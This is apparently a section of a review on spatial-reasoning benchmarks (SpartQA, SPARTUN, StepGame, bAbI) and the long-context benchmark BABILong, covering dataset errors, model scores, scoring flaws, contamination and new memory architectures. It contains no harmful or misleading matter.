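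The students who wrote SpartQA's descriptions left things out on purpose, so yes/no questions can have a third answer, "do not know". In one example, a blue circle is above a big triangle and a square is to the left of the triangle. The reader can't tell whether the square is to the left of the circle, because the circle may be above the triangle and also far to the left. StepGame's arithmetic would put the triangle at (0, 0), the circle at (0, 1) and the square at (−1, 0), which places the square to the lower left of the circle. SpartQA's treatment is closer to how people use "above" and "left".

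Because writing questions by hand is slow, Mirzaee and colleagues also wrote a program that generates descriptions of NLVR scenes and questions of the same four types. It produced more than 93,000 training questions.

Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi extended this program into SPARTUN, which covers sixteen types of relation: six directions (including in front and behind), near and far, and eight ways in which two regions can touch, overlap or contain each other. Its rules can combine different types. For example, if A is inside X, X is in front of Y, and Y contains B, then A is in front of B. If A and C are both inside X, nothing follows about how A and C are related, and the program generates no questions about them.

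The same paper introduced ReSQ, a set of yes/no questions that volunteers wrote about existing descriptions of real photographs. One description mentions a grey house with plants on the balcony, and a question asks whether the plants are in the house. The labeled answer is "yes". Answering requires knowledge of balconies as well as spatial words, so ReSQ is a less pure test of inference than the other benchmarks, but it better tests whether a model's skill is useful on text written by people.

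### Does practice on synthetic stories help with human ones?

Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi trained BERT on different synthetic benchmarks and then on the small human-written training sets. The table gives accuracy in percent on the human-written test questions.

| Extra training | SpartQA, find the relation | SpartQA, yes/no | ReSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.2 | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| SpartQA's synthetic stories | 48.1 | 39.9 | 55.1 |
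| StepGame | 11.7 | 44.1 | 60.1 |
| SPARTUN | 50.6 | 48.3 | 63.6 |
| *Always the most common answer* | 24.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 |
| *People* | 95.2 | 90.7 | 90.4 |

Training on SPARTUN helped BERT a lot with finding relations and a little with ReSQ. No synthetic training helped with SpartQA's yes/no questions, on which BERT always scored lower than giving the same answer every time would. The SpartQA columns cover only 77 and 143 questions, so differences of a few points there are not meaningful. The six-point gain on ReSQ, which has 610 questions, is probably real, but it leaves BERT 27 points below human performance.

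Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi attribute SPARTUN's advantage to its wide range of relations and expressions. The table partly supports this. StepGame has much longer reasoning chains than the human questions need but covers only directions, and it helped less than SPARTUN on ReSQ and not at all on the other two tests.

The SpartQA paper tested BERT on human-written questions after training it on synthetic data. Most of the gain came from training to answer the generated questions, and very little from seeing more spatial sentences. BERT averaged 30.2% without the synthetic stories, 32.9% after training on the stories alone, and 47.3% after also training to answer the generated questions.

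Transfer between synthetic tests was far stronger. BERT needed about 1,000 examples to reach 99% on bAbI after training on SpartQA's stories, and twice as many without that training. With 500 examples of path finding, BERT scored 34.5% on its own and between 99% and 100% after extra training on any of the synthetic benchmarks, including StepGame.

Mirzaee's group also checked for shortcuts in their own data by changing the names of shapes, colours, sizes and relations without changing the reasoning required. XLNet, the best of their three models, fell from 98.0% to 84.9% on questions about finding blocks, and BERT fell from 87.1% to 69.4%. They then slightly altered relation questions that the models had answered correctly, so that the answer to each one changed. XLNet got half of the altered questions right.

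### Errors in StepGame's templates

Li and colleagues checked each of StepGame's 214 templates and found 14 mistakes. One template for "below" produces sentences such as "P is placed at the bottom of Q" when the answer key has Q below P. A sentence that places one object above and to the right of another, at 45 degrees, is listed under three different relations, so it is unclear which one is meant. Another template leaves out one of the two objects. Li and colleagues suspect that nobody checked the crowd workers' answers carefully enough.

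A small rate of error grows quickly with the length of the story. About 7.6% of the one-relation stories contain a faulty sentence. If every sentence carries the same risk, a story with ten relations has at least one faulty sentence with probability

`1 − (1 − 0.076)¹⁰ ≈ 0.55`

and Li's group counted 54.3%. With distractors the figure was 74.2%. Fewer answers than that are wrong, since a faulty sentence does no harm if it lies off the route between the two letters.

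The faulty sentences matter less for models trained on StepGame than for models that already know English. When the training and test stories share a mistake, a network can learn that "P is placed at the bottom of Q" means Q is below P. BERT very probably did, since it scored 98% on the one-relation questions, and fewer than 98% of those have a correct sentence. GPT-3 or ChatGPT, answering from a few examples, would take the sentence at its ordinary meaning and be marked wrong. Earlier StepGame evaluations therefore somewhat understated these models' ability.

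Li's group corrected the templates they could and removed the sentences that couldn't be repaired. They then solved the whole benchmark with a program that doesn't use a language model. It matches each sentence to its template, turns it into a relation, and uses logic rules written by Yang's group to add up the steps. It answered every question correctly at every length. Like the hand-built solutions to bAbI, it requires knowing the templates in advance.

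*Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024), by the same researchers, proposes a more realistic test that uses simulated real-world scenes instead of lettered points. The researchers objected that StepGame's grid gives every story exactly one solution, and that the solutions are not very complex. The first objection matters more, because a description of a real room usually fits many arrangements. A test that accepts only one of them checks whether a model knows the test's convention as well as whether it can reason.

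### Reading the relations or combining them

A model that answers a StepGame question has to understand each sentence, find the route between the two letters and add up the steps. Li's group tested these abilities separately. To test understanding, they asked GPT models to turn single sentences into relations, using the 200 correct templates. GPT-3's largest version, Davinci, made 2 mistakes, ChatGPT made 8 and Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, made 119. When Davinci only translated the sentences into relations and the logic rules did the remaining steps, the combined system made 2 mistakes in 1,000 questions. Both came from a sentence that places an object between 2 and 3 on a clock face, which Davinci translated as "right" when the answer key had "upper right".

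Davinci did much worse when it had to do everything itself. The table shows accuracy in percent on the corrected stories without distractors.

| Model | Method | 1 relation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | answer at once | 77 | 42 | 21 | 25 | 22 |
| Davinci | GPT-4 finds the route, then step by step | not tested | not tested | 65 | 45 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | answer at once | 100 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 25 |
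| GPT-4 | step by step | not tested | 80 | 75 | 85 | 65 |
| GPT-4 | finds the route first, then step by step | not tested | not tested | 85 | 90 | 95 |

Davinci could read nearly every sentence, and in the second row it also had the route, but it still got about half the questions wrong. It must have made its mistakes while working along the route. GPT-4 could do that step, and finding the route first helped it most on the longest chains. Each GPT-4 score is based on only 20 questions, so one question is worth five points.

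Part of the gain may come from differences in the information the prompts gave the model. The step-by-step prompt included the rule that every relation is one step on a grid, with the vector for each. The direct-answer prompt listed the possible answers and explained clock faces, but did not mention the grid. A model that was not given the grid rule and answered "right" where the key had "lower right" may have reasoned well about an ordinary scene.

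Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, tested newer models on the same benchmark. They presented each problem as the original story, as a list of relations the model had extracted, or as a small grid. A program drew the grid from the extracted relations and kept only the objects relevant to the question.

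| Model | Input | 1 relation | 3 | 5 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | story | 93 | 50 | 36 | 27 | 44.7 |
| | list | 88 | 48 | 35 | 26 | 42.1 |
| | grid | 92 | 88 | 87 | 82 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | story | 94 | 72 | 65 | 50 | 67.0 |
| | list | 89 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 60.6 |
| | grid | 92 | 87 | 86 | 78 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | story | 99 | 85 | 79 | 58 | 74.3 |
| | list | 100 | 77 | 57 | 39 | 64.5 |
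| | grid | 92 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 88.1 |

Replacing the varied sentences with a plain list of relations made all three models worse, so wording was not their main difficulty. The grid helped because the program that drew it had already combined the relations, so the model only had to compare two positions. Yang's and Li's groups divided the work the same way, with a language model reading off the answer at the end.

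The GPT-5.1 scores for stories probably understate the model's ability. It used about 250 tokens (short pieces of text) per question on average, compared with about 2,000 for Qwen3-32B, so it must have written out almost no reasoning. The grid method used more than 15,000 tokens. With the prompts that Li's group designed, GPT-5.1 averaged 86.0% without a grid, only two points less than with one.

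Rajpal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on reading relations and combining them. They gave Qwen3-32B the correct relations, which ruled out reading errors. The table shows its accuracy in percent. The question samples differ, so only the larger gaps are meaningful.

| What Qwen3-32B received | StepGame | SPARTUN |
|---|---|---|
| the story | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| a list of the correct relations | 72.0 | 84.1 |
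| a grid drawn from the correct relations | 100.0 | 89.1 |

On StepGame, perfect reading raised the model's score by 5 points, and having the relations combined for it added another 28. On SPARTUN, the gains were about 17 points from reading and 5 from combining. SPARTUN's stories use pronouns, several ways of referring to one object and many more types of relation. All three models also extracted relations less accurately from these stories, scoring 78 to 88 out of 100, compared with 94 to 95 on StepGame, on a measure that penalizes both missed and invented relations.

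Rajpal's group also had a GPT model label the causes of GPT-5.1's 72 mistakes on 250 StepGame stories. It attributed 54% of them to a failure to combine relations and 63% to difficult wording, with many mistakes getting both labels. The test with correct relations directly measured the effect of removing reading errors, although for a different model, and it suggested that reading matters less than these labels imply. The labels are one model's assessment of another's reasoning.

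On ReSQ, where no question needs more than two relations, GPT-5.1 scored 82.6% from the original descriptions and 85.4% with a grid. BERT's best score four years earlier was 63.6%, and people scored 90.4% on a sample. Models have therefore closed most of the gap with people on human-written text, but they still fail on long artificial chains when they answer briefly.

### Newer spatial tests

More recent benchmarks treat bAbI mainly as a starting point to improve on. *SpaRC and SpaRP* (2024) describes bAbI's two spatial tasks as simplistic and small, and builds on SPARTUN and StepGame instead. *QSTRBench* tests language models on qualitative calculi, which are formal systems of relations with fixed rules for combining them. It acknowledges that bAbI tests combining directions to a limited extent.

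*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) groups bAbI, SpartQA and StepGame together as tests that rely on multiple-choice formats, common sense or highly predictable sentences and lack complex spatial logic. The criticism of predictable sentences is fair for bAbI and also for StepGame, since a program can recognize all of StepGame's templates. But StepGame doesn't rely on common sense, because its questions are about lettered points on a grid. In the paper's own benchmark, Spatial-Gym, a model acts step by step in an environment where several rules apply at once, and it can undo moves.

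The stories in StepGame, SpartQA and SPARTUN describe scenes in which nothing moves, although most of bAbI's tasks were about movement. *Grid-Bench* (2026), which cites StepGame, returns to movement by testing whether language models can predict how a discrete world changes.

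## Large language models on the bAbI tasks, alone and inside long texts

The networks that mastered bAbI between 2015 and 2020 were trained on thousands of its questions. Large language models usually have no such training and must answer from a prompt containing instructions, a story, a question and perhaps a few worked examples, using what they learned from general text. In this setting, many models failed tasks that small networks had solved years before. Researchers then made the test harder by scattering the stories through long books. The resulting benchmark, BABILong, has become a common test of how well models use long inputs.

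### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on seven bAbI tasks in seven languages. Given only the story, the model got 60% of the questions right with the best prompt. When the researchers hid the story in 128,000 tokens of other text, it got between 25% and 41% right, depending on the method. Much stronger models have come out since Llama 3.1's release in 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

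The evidence on the strongest models is thinner and conflicting. According to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), even the leading models have not saturated BABILong's version of task 3 (three supporting facts), meaning their scores still leave room for improvement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BABILong* database, which covers 526,202 test items and 83 models, labels the benchmark as saturated. Both may be right, since the label covers the whole benchmark and the paper discusses only one of its hardest tasks.

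Developers now often report long-text ability on other tests. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) uses LOFT and MRCR-V2. On a test of questions about whole collections of documents, *CorpusQA* (2026) reports 82.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 80.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with 128,000 tokens of input, and 50.7% for Gemini with a million. The strongest models of 2025 could therefore use inputs of a length at which the small Llama model failed on bAbI, though the questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

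### Failing tasks that small networks had solved

In *BABILong*, Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed results for prompted models on the original tasks. They measured the models' accuracy on the stories alone before hiding the stories in books. The table gives the median accuracy in percent, next to the scores of the fully extended memory network that Weston's group trained in 2015 on 1,000 examples per task, with the supporting facts marked.

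| Task | Statements in the story | Statements needed | Prompted language models (median) | Memory network trained in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single supporting fact | 2–10 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 2. Two supporting facts | 2–68 | 2 | 64 | 100 |
| 3. Three supporting facts | 4–320 | 3 | 38 | 100 |
| 4. Two-argument relations | 2 | 1 | 55 | 100 |
| 5. Three-argument relations | 2–126 | 1 | 80 | 98 |
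| 6. Yes/no questions | 2–26 | 1 | 91 | 100 |
| 7. Counting | 2–52 | 1–10 | 28 | 85 |
| 8. Lists/sets | 2–50 | 1–8 | 77 | 91 |

Only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 85% on two supporting facts, and no model reached 80% on three.

The two columns measure different things. When researchers called a task solved, they meant that a network could learn it from examples. The 2015 network had a thousand stories to learn which sentences matter and that a question containing "before the kitchen" is about an object's previous location. A prompted model gets two or three examples and has to infer whatever they don't make clear.

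For tasks 2 and 3, the prompt states that an item travels with the person who picked it up and stays where that person drops it, the same rules Lee's group had programmed by hand. So a model that fails these tasks has been given the rules but doesn't apply them reliably over a long series of events.

Long stories explain some of the failures, since a task 3 story can have 320 statements. They can't explain the failures on task 4, whose stories have two statements. Weston's group wrote this task to catch methods that ignore word order. One story places the garden south of the bathroom and the bedroom north of it, and asks what is south of the bathroom. Guessing between the garden and the bedroom would be right half the time, and the median model scored 55% on the task.

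Kuratov's group found tasks 7, 15 and 19 the hardest overall. Path finding (task 19) had also been hard for trained networks, but the 2015 memory network scored 100% on task 15, basic deduction. If models could get the answers from general knowledge about animals, as Saparov and He had worried, task 15 should have been one of the easiest.

Some of the low scores may come from how the researchers asked the questions and marked the answers. In a worked example in the task 3 prompt, the question is where the football was before the *bedroom*, but the sample answer begins "Before the kitchen". Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may not be the best possible.

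The scoring method may matter more. According to *Voltic* (2026), which tests a new kind of memory, the official scoring program keeps only the text before the first full stop and checks whether the right word occurs in it. If a model writes that Mary took the milk in the garden, and then in a second sentence that she carried it to the office, the program drops the second sentence, which has the answer, and marks the model wrong. It would accept the reply "the garden or the office". If the 2024 scores came from the same program, they understate the ability of any model that reasons before it answers.

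Hengle's group let their model reason first, which raised its accuracy on the stories alone from 51% to 60%. They counted an output as correct if it included the right answer, so long reasoning that mentioned several rooms may also have had more chances to pass. Much earlier, Yang's group had GPT-3 translate the sentences for a logic program, which then answered almost every question correctly, showing that GPT-3 could interpret the sentences.

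### How BABILong hides a story in a book

BABILong keeps the bAbI stories and questions and adds irrelevant text. The text comes from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. Building one example takes four steps:

1. Take a story, its question and its answer from the bAbI data.
2. Split a book into sentences and add them in their original order until the text reaches the chosen length.
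3. Insert the story's statements at random points between the book's sentences, keeping the statements in order.
4. Put the question at the beginning or end, along with the instructions and worked examples.

One sample story has four statements. Sandra travels to the office, picks up the football there, goes to the garden and then goes to the bathroom. The question asked is where the football was before the bathroom, and the answer is the garden. The book in this sample is about landscape gardening, so it often mentions gardens in sentences unrelated to Sandra. The program that splits the book also treats the full stop in "Mr." as the end of a sentence, so the finished text reads "said Mr. Sandra travelled to the office. Ellison".

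Without the irrelevant book text, a typical example has about 120 tokens. The 128,000-token version has about 89,000 words, roughly the length of a novel, so the story makes up less than a thousandth of it. The released files go up to 10 million tokens, and the program can produce longer texts. Kuratov's group released 100 questions for each of ten tasks at each length, and a larger set with 1,000 for each of five tasks.

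The stories already contain distractors that make it hard to work out the answer, and the added book text also makes it hard to find the story.

In most earlier tests with long inputs, a model had to find one odd sentence, such as one giving a "magic number", in a collection of essays. Newer models often did this perfectly. Kuratov and colleagues wanted a test in which the model also had to combine what it found.

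### How much of the text the models used

Kuratov's group tested 34 models and counted a score of at least 85% as satisfactory. On questions that required a single fact, most models reached this score only in texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 reached it in texts of up to 16,000 tokens, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and a large Qwen 2.5 model in texts of up to 64,000. GPT-4 accepts 128,000 tokens, so it used about an eighth of its capacity. The group reported that popular models effectively use only 10% to 20% of the text they can take in.

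That figure depends on the task and the pass mark, which Kuratov and colleagues say others should adapt to their own purposes. Even on the easiest task, it ranged from 5% to 50% across models. On questions with two supporting facts, every model fell below the 85% pass mark once the researchers added book text, so by that measure the models used none of the added text.

The position of the statements mattered as well as the length of the text. When all the statements were in the same quarter of the text, GPT-4 Turbo had the most trouble finding them in the middle. Gemini's safety filter blocked up to 14% of the longer requests, and the main comparison counts only the questions Gemini answered.

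A common alternative to long inputs is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks out passages that resemble the question and gives the language model only those. On questions that require a single fact, this method reached about 60% accuracy regardless of text length. Retrieving individual sentences worked better than retrieving blocks of 512 tokens, and raising the number of sentences from five to twenty didn't help. On questions that require two or three facts, accuracy fell below random guessing.

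For example, in one story Mary gets the milk and later travels to the hallway, and the question is where the milk is. The search finds the first sentence because it mentions milk, but misses the second because it mentions nothing in the question. Even when a question needs only one fact, such as where Mary is, the search can lose the order of the sentences, and the answer depends on which of her moves came last.

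The memory network of 2015 had avoided this problem by searching twice, the second time with both the question and the first fact. The retrieval in BABILong searched once, and Kuratov's group did not try to optimize it. Their results show only that a single search for similar sentences works poorly on bAbI, not that retrieval fails on long texts. They also tested GPT-4 on only 50 questions at each length.

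*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) also reports that, on 200 BABILong questions, all three models did better with the full text than with retrieved passages. However, the margins of error overlapped, and the texts had at most 4,000 tokens, so there was little need to search them.

### Small models that learned to ignore the books

Some of the smallest models in the 2024 study scored best. One was the recurrent memory transformer (RMT), built on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 137 million parameters. RMT cuts the text into segments of 512 tokens and reads them one at a time, each together with 16 memory vectors. After each segment, it rewrites the vectors and passes them to the next segment. It answers the question from these vectors, and the memory stays the same size however long the text is.

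Kuratov's group trained a separate copy of the model on each task, using 10,000 examples. The training texts grew from one segment to 32, or about 16,000 tokens. The trained models then answered questions about texts of 10 million tokens with high accuracy. ARMT, a version with an added associative memory, answered questions that depended on a single fact in texts of 50 million tokens, about 3,000 times the length of its longest training texts.

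In an example with two facts, the RMT's memory vectors hardly changed while the model read the book and changed visibly when a bAbI sentence arrived. The model had learned to recognize and store those sentences, which explains how it could handle texts so much longer than those in training. If book text barely changes the memory, ten million tokens of it are not much harder than ten thousand. However, accuracy on these longer texts varied between training runs.

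Ordinary language models improved with training too. After training on 1,000 examples of task 1, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B scored above 90% on it at every length they could read (up to 16,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and 32,000 for Mistral). When tested without book text, GPT-3.5 also improved on tasks 2 to 5, but Mistral got worse. Mistral had probably learned something that works only for single-fact questions, such as reporting the last place mentioned with a person's name.

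These successes show that a model can do the BABILong tasks, but not that a 137-million-parameter model handles long text better than GPT-4. The small models had trained on 10,000 questions from the same source as the test, while GPT-4 had seen a few examples in its prompt.

### Does the test measure reasoning?

The bAbI sentences are easy to distinguish from the text around them, which comes from books published before 1919 and rarely contains sentences like "Sandra journeyed to the bathroom." A program that kept only sentences pairing one of a few first names with a verb such as "went", "grabbed" or "dropped" would remove nearly all the book text and leave the original story. Small networks had already solved those stories by 2016. For a model trained on the benchmark, BABILong therefore mostly tests whether it can filter sentences and remember a few facts for a long time.

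Kuratov and colleagues largely accept this. They write that the task sentences are short and similar, which helps a model tell them apart from the book, but that the stories' own distractors use the same names and rooms. They acknowledge that the small vocabulary makes the tasks easier for trained models, but say it would be easy to enlarge in a later version.

Hengle and colleagues make the same criticism of long-text tests in general. If the added text differs too much from the facts, a model can pick out the facts by their appearance without understanding how they relate to the question. In their benchmark, the added text can be generated sentences that resemble the facts, text from other collections, or random noise.

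For prompted models the objection is weaker, because many of them fail even when there is no added text to filter out. On single facts, the median model starts at 99%, so any drop in longer texts must come from finding or remembering the fact. On three facts it starts at 38%, so most of the difficulty is there before any book text is added. In tests by Hengle's group, a model asked to reason step by step missed 40% of the questions with no added text and 75% at 128,000 tokens. By this rough measure, more than half of the failures at 128,000 tokens had nothing to do with length.

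Kuratov's group also compared BABILong with MMLU, a broad knowledge exam with short questions. Models ranked similarly on both when the BABILong tasks had no book text added, but the agreement weakened as the text got longer. At 64,000 tokens, BABILong's correlation with MMLU was 0.455, while that of RULER, another synthetic test of long inputs, was 0.910. Kuratov's group takes this as a sign that BABILong measures differences in how models handle length and that RULER mostly doesn't. They may be right, but a low correlation doesn't show what a test measures, as with the rankings that Liu's group compared. Random error also lowers correlations, and most models answered only 100 questions per task at the longer lengths.

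It is still unclear whether a good BABILong score predicts how well a model handles real documents, as Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge. *BudgetBench* (2026) cites a finding from HELMET, a benchmark of practical long-text tasks, that synthetic tasks don't reliably predict how well models do on practical ones.

### Can a model have seen the answers?

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which may include the questions researchers later use to test them, a problem called contamination. Kuratov and colleagues claim that generated benchmarks such as bAbI and BABILong are "immune to this type of contamination" because a program can always write new examples.

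The first bAbI task allows 120 different statements, so a ten-statement story can take more than 10²⁰ forms. A generator could therefore, as claimed, produce new stories that are almost certainly not on the web.

According to its documentation, BABILong's test set mixes all the test samples from the original bAbI release with book text, so only the arrangement of story and book is new. The stories and their answers have been public since 2015, and some appear in papers and tutorials, including the football story that Smerity printed. Hugging Face also hosts files of BABILong's own questions and a separate 5,000-sample training set.

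*Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large collections of web text, found the same routes of contamination in other benchmarks. Blogs and papers quote test questions as examples, and new benchmarks and quizzes reuse old questions. In most cases of contamination, the text contained both the question and the correct answer.

It is unclear how much this helps a model on bAbI. "Where is Mary?" appears with thousands of stories and has different answers in many of them, so a model must recognize the story before it can recall the answer. The 2024 results suggest that most models hadn't memorized the test, since otherwise the median score on three supporting facts would have been higher than 38%. The results can't rule out a milder effect. A model trained on many bAbI stories can more easily spot their sentences in a book, and may have learned that the latest move usually determines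 the answer.

Researchers could compare a model's scores on the released stories with its scores on new ones. The code for bAbI is public, and Tamari's group rebuilt the simulator to produce new mixtures.

### Seven languages

Hengle and colleagues' benchmark, MLRBench, asks the same questions in English, German, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese, so a lower score in one language can't come from harder questions. Each language has 1,000 questions at eight text lengths, from the story alone to 128,000 tokens. The seven tasks cover single facts, yes/no questions, relations between things, chains of facts, counting, lists and uncertain information.

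They argue that generated text makes contamination unlikely. The reservation about BABILong also applies here, because the stories derive from bAbI, whose original release included a Hindi version.

The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in percent, averaged over all the languages. In the last row, a search program first picks out 100 pieces of the text.

| Method | Story only | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
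|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 51.3 | 40.6 | 35.7 | 32.5 | 31.7 |
| With worked examples | 52.1 | 46.8 | 42.3 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Step by step | 59.8 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 38.2 | 25.3 |
| Search, then step by step | not tested | 47.3 | 44.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 |

Reasoning step by step was the best method for short texts and the worst for the longest. Retrieving passages first made little difference up to 16,000 tokens but prevented most of the decline beyond that length. These results look more favourable to retrieval than those of the BABILong study, but the search program here returned 100 passages, far more than the 5 to 20 sentences in that study.

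Accuracy also differed widely between tasks. In English, with one of the two search programs, accuracy on questions that required finding a single fact was 76% to 78% at the four lengths in the published breakdown. On questions that required combining a chain of facts, it was 13% to 22%, about what guessing among six rooms would give.

Hengle's group found a wide gap in accuracy between languages with plenty of training text and those with little, mainly on questions that require combining several facts or recognizing that the information is missing. The gap appears even between European languages on easy questions. With step-by-step prompts, the model answered 42% to 76% of single-fact questions correctly in English and 25% to 53% in German.

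The multilingual study's main finding is that models use less than 30% of the length they accept. It counted a length as usable if accuracy stayed within 30% of the best score on stories alone, which was a cutoff of 41.9%. The best method was above the cutoff at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the model's limit, but scored 41.6% at 64,000 and 41.4% at 128,000. If the study had allowed a drop of 31%, the model's full 128,000 tokens would have counted as usable. The BABILong study required 85% accuracy, so the two estimates of usable length are not comparable, although they are similar.

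### A showcase for new kinds of memory

A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows steeply with the length of the text. Many researchers are looking for more efficient designs, and BABILong has become a popular benchmark for demonstrating them.

*Titans* (2025) introduces a model with a memory module that keeps learning while it reads, by changing its own weights. The paper reports that a small version, fine-tuned on BABILong, beat GPT-4 and a version of Llama 3.1 that was about 70 times its size and used retrieval. The scores for the other models came from the BABILong paper, where GPT-4 had worked from a prompt, so the comparison with GPT-4 is again between a model trained on the benchmark's questions and one that was not. *Titans* also reports a win without fine-tuning.

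A few months later, *ATLAS* (2025) introduced a successor to Titans whose memory learns from a stretch of recent text instead of one token at a time. After fine-tuning, the two models performed about equally up to a million tokens, but at 10 million Titans declined while ATLAS stayed above 80%. Its designers attribute this to the better memory. Another group rebuilt Titans for *Titans Revisited* (2025) and tested it on ordinary language modelling, recommendations and forecasting. The memory helped, but updating it during reading was not enough for meaningful learning with the rest of the network fixed.

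Other designs work under much tighter limits. *STILL* (2026) gives Llama 3.1 8B a working memory of 256 tokens. The table shows the percent accuracy on task 1 of the new method and two others under the same limit.

| Method | Story only | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window (recent tokens only) | 93 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| LoLCATs | 100 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| STILL | 100 | 45 | 22 | 10 |

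STILL is clearly the best of the three, but at 4,000 tokens all of them do worse than random guessing among the six rooms. This test mainly measures how much a method forgets.

Several papers use only part of the benchmark. *Dropping the Anchor* (2026) tests tasks 1, 3 and 5 at up to 128,000 tokens and describes them as increasing in reasoning depth. But by the BABILong paper's count, task 5 needs one supporting fact and task 3 needs three, and the median model did much better on task 5. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) uses tasks 1 to 5 and cuts off every answer after 20 tokens, which leaves no room to reason before answering.

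The table sets out the conditions in some of these studies.

| Study | Model and preparation | Tasks | Longest text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuratov and colleagues | language models with a prompt | 1–5 | 128,000 |
| Kuratov and colleagues | small models, 10,000 training examples per task | 1–5 | 50 million (task 1) |
| *Titans* | small model with fine-tuning | one | 10 million |
| *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* | 4,000 training examples of up to 8,000 tokens | part of task 3 | 128,000 |
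| *STILL* | Llama 3.1 8B with a 256-token memory | 1–5 | 4,000 |
| *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* | new memory designs, short answers only | 1–5 | 16,000 |
| *Voltic* | new memory design, short answers only | 1–3 | 2,000 |

A BABILong score can therefore come from an input of two pages or fifty million tokens, and from a model trained on no examples of the task or on ten thousand.

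Even within a study, scores at different lengths are not cleanly comparable. *Voltic* notes that the questions in the released files sometimes differ between lengths, so a change in score may come from the questions rather than the length. A task 3 story without book text can have 1,252 tokens, more than the longest example in the "1,000-token" set. Many studies also use the release with 100 questions per task and length. At 50% accuracy, chance alone can shift such a score by about ten points either way, which is more than some of the differences between designs.

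Memory size is as important to compare as text length. *GradMem* (2026) compares three ways of adding memory to GPT-2 on tasks 1 to 5. GradMem and the RMT each carry 6,144 numbers from one part of the text to the next. ARMT, which reached 50 million tokens, carries about 3.5 million numbers, more than 500 times as many.

*Extending LLM Context via Associative Recurrent Memory* (2026) tests ARMT on other kinds of text by adding it to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and training it on several datasets. On the shortest inputs of one dataset, the unmodified model scored 0.380 for word overlap with the correct answer, and the versions with memory scored about 0.357. These inputs fit entirely within the unmodified model's context window, so memory had little to add. On a dataset about contracts, ARMT did significantly better at every length after further general training.
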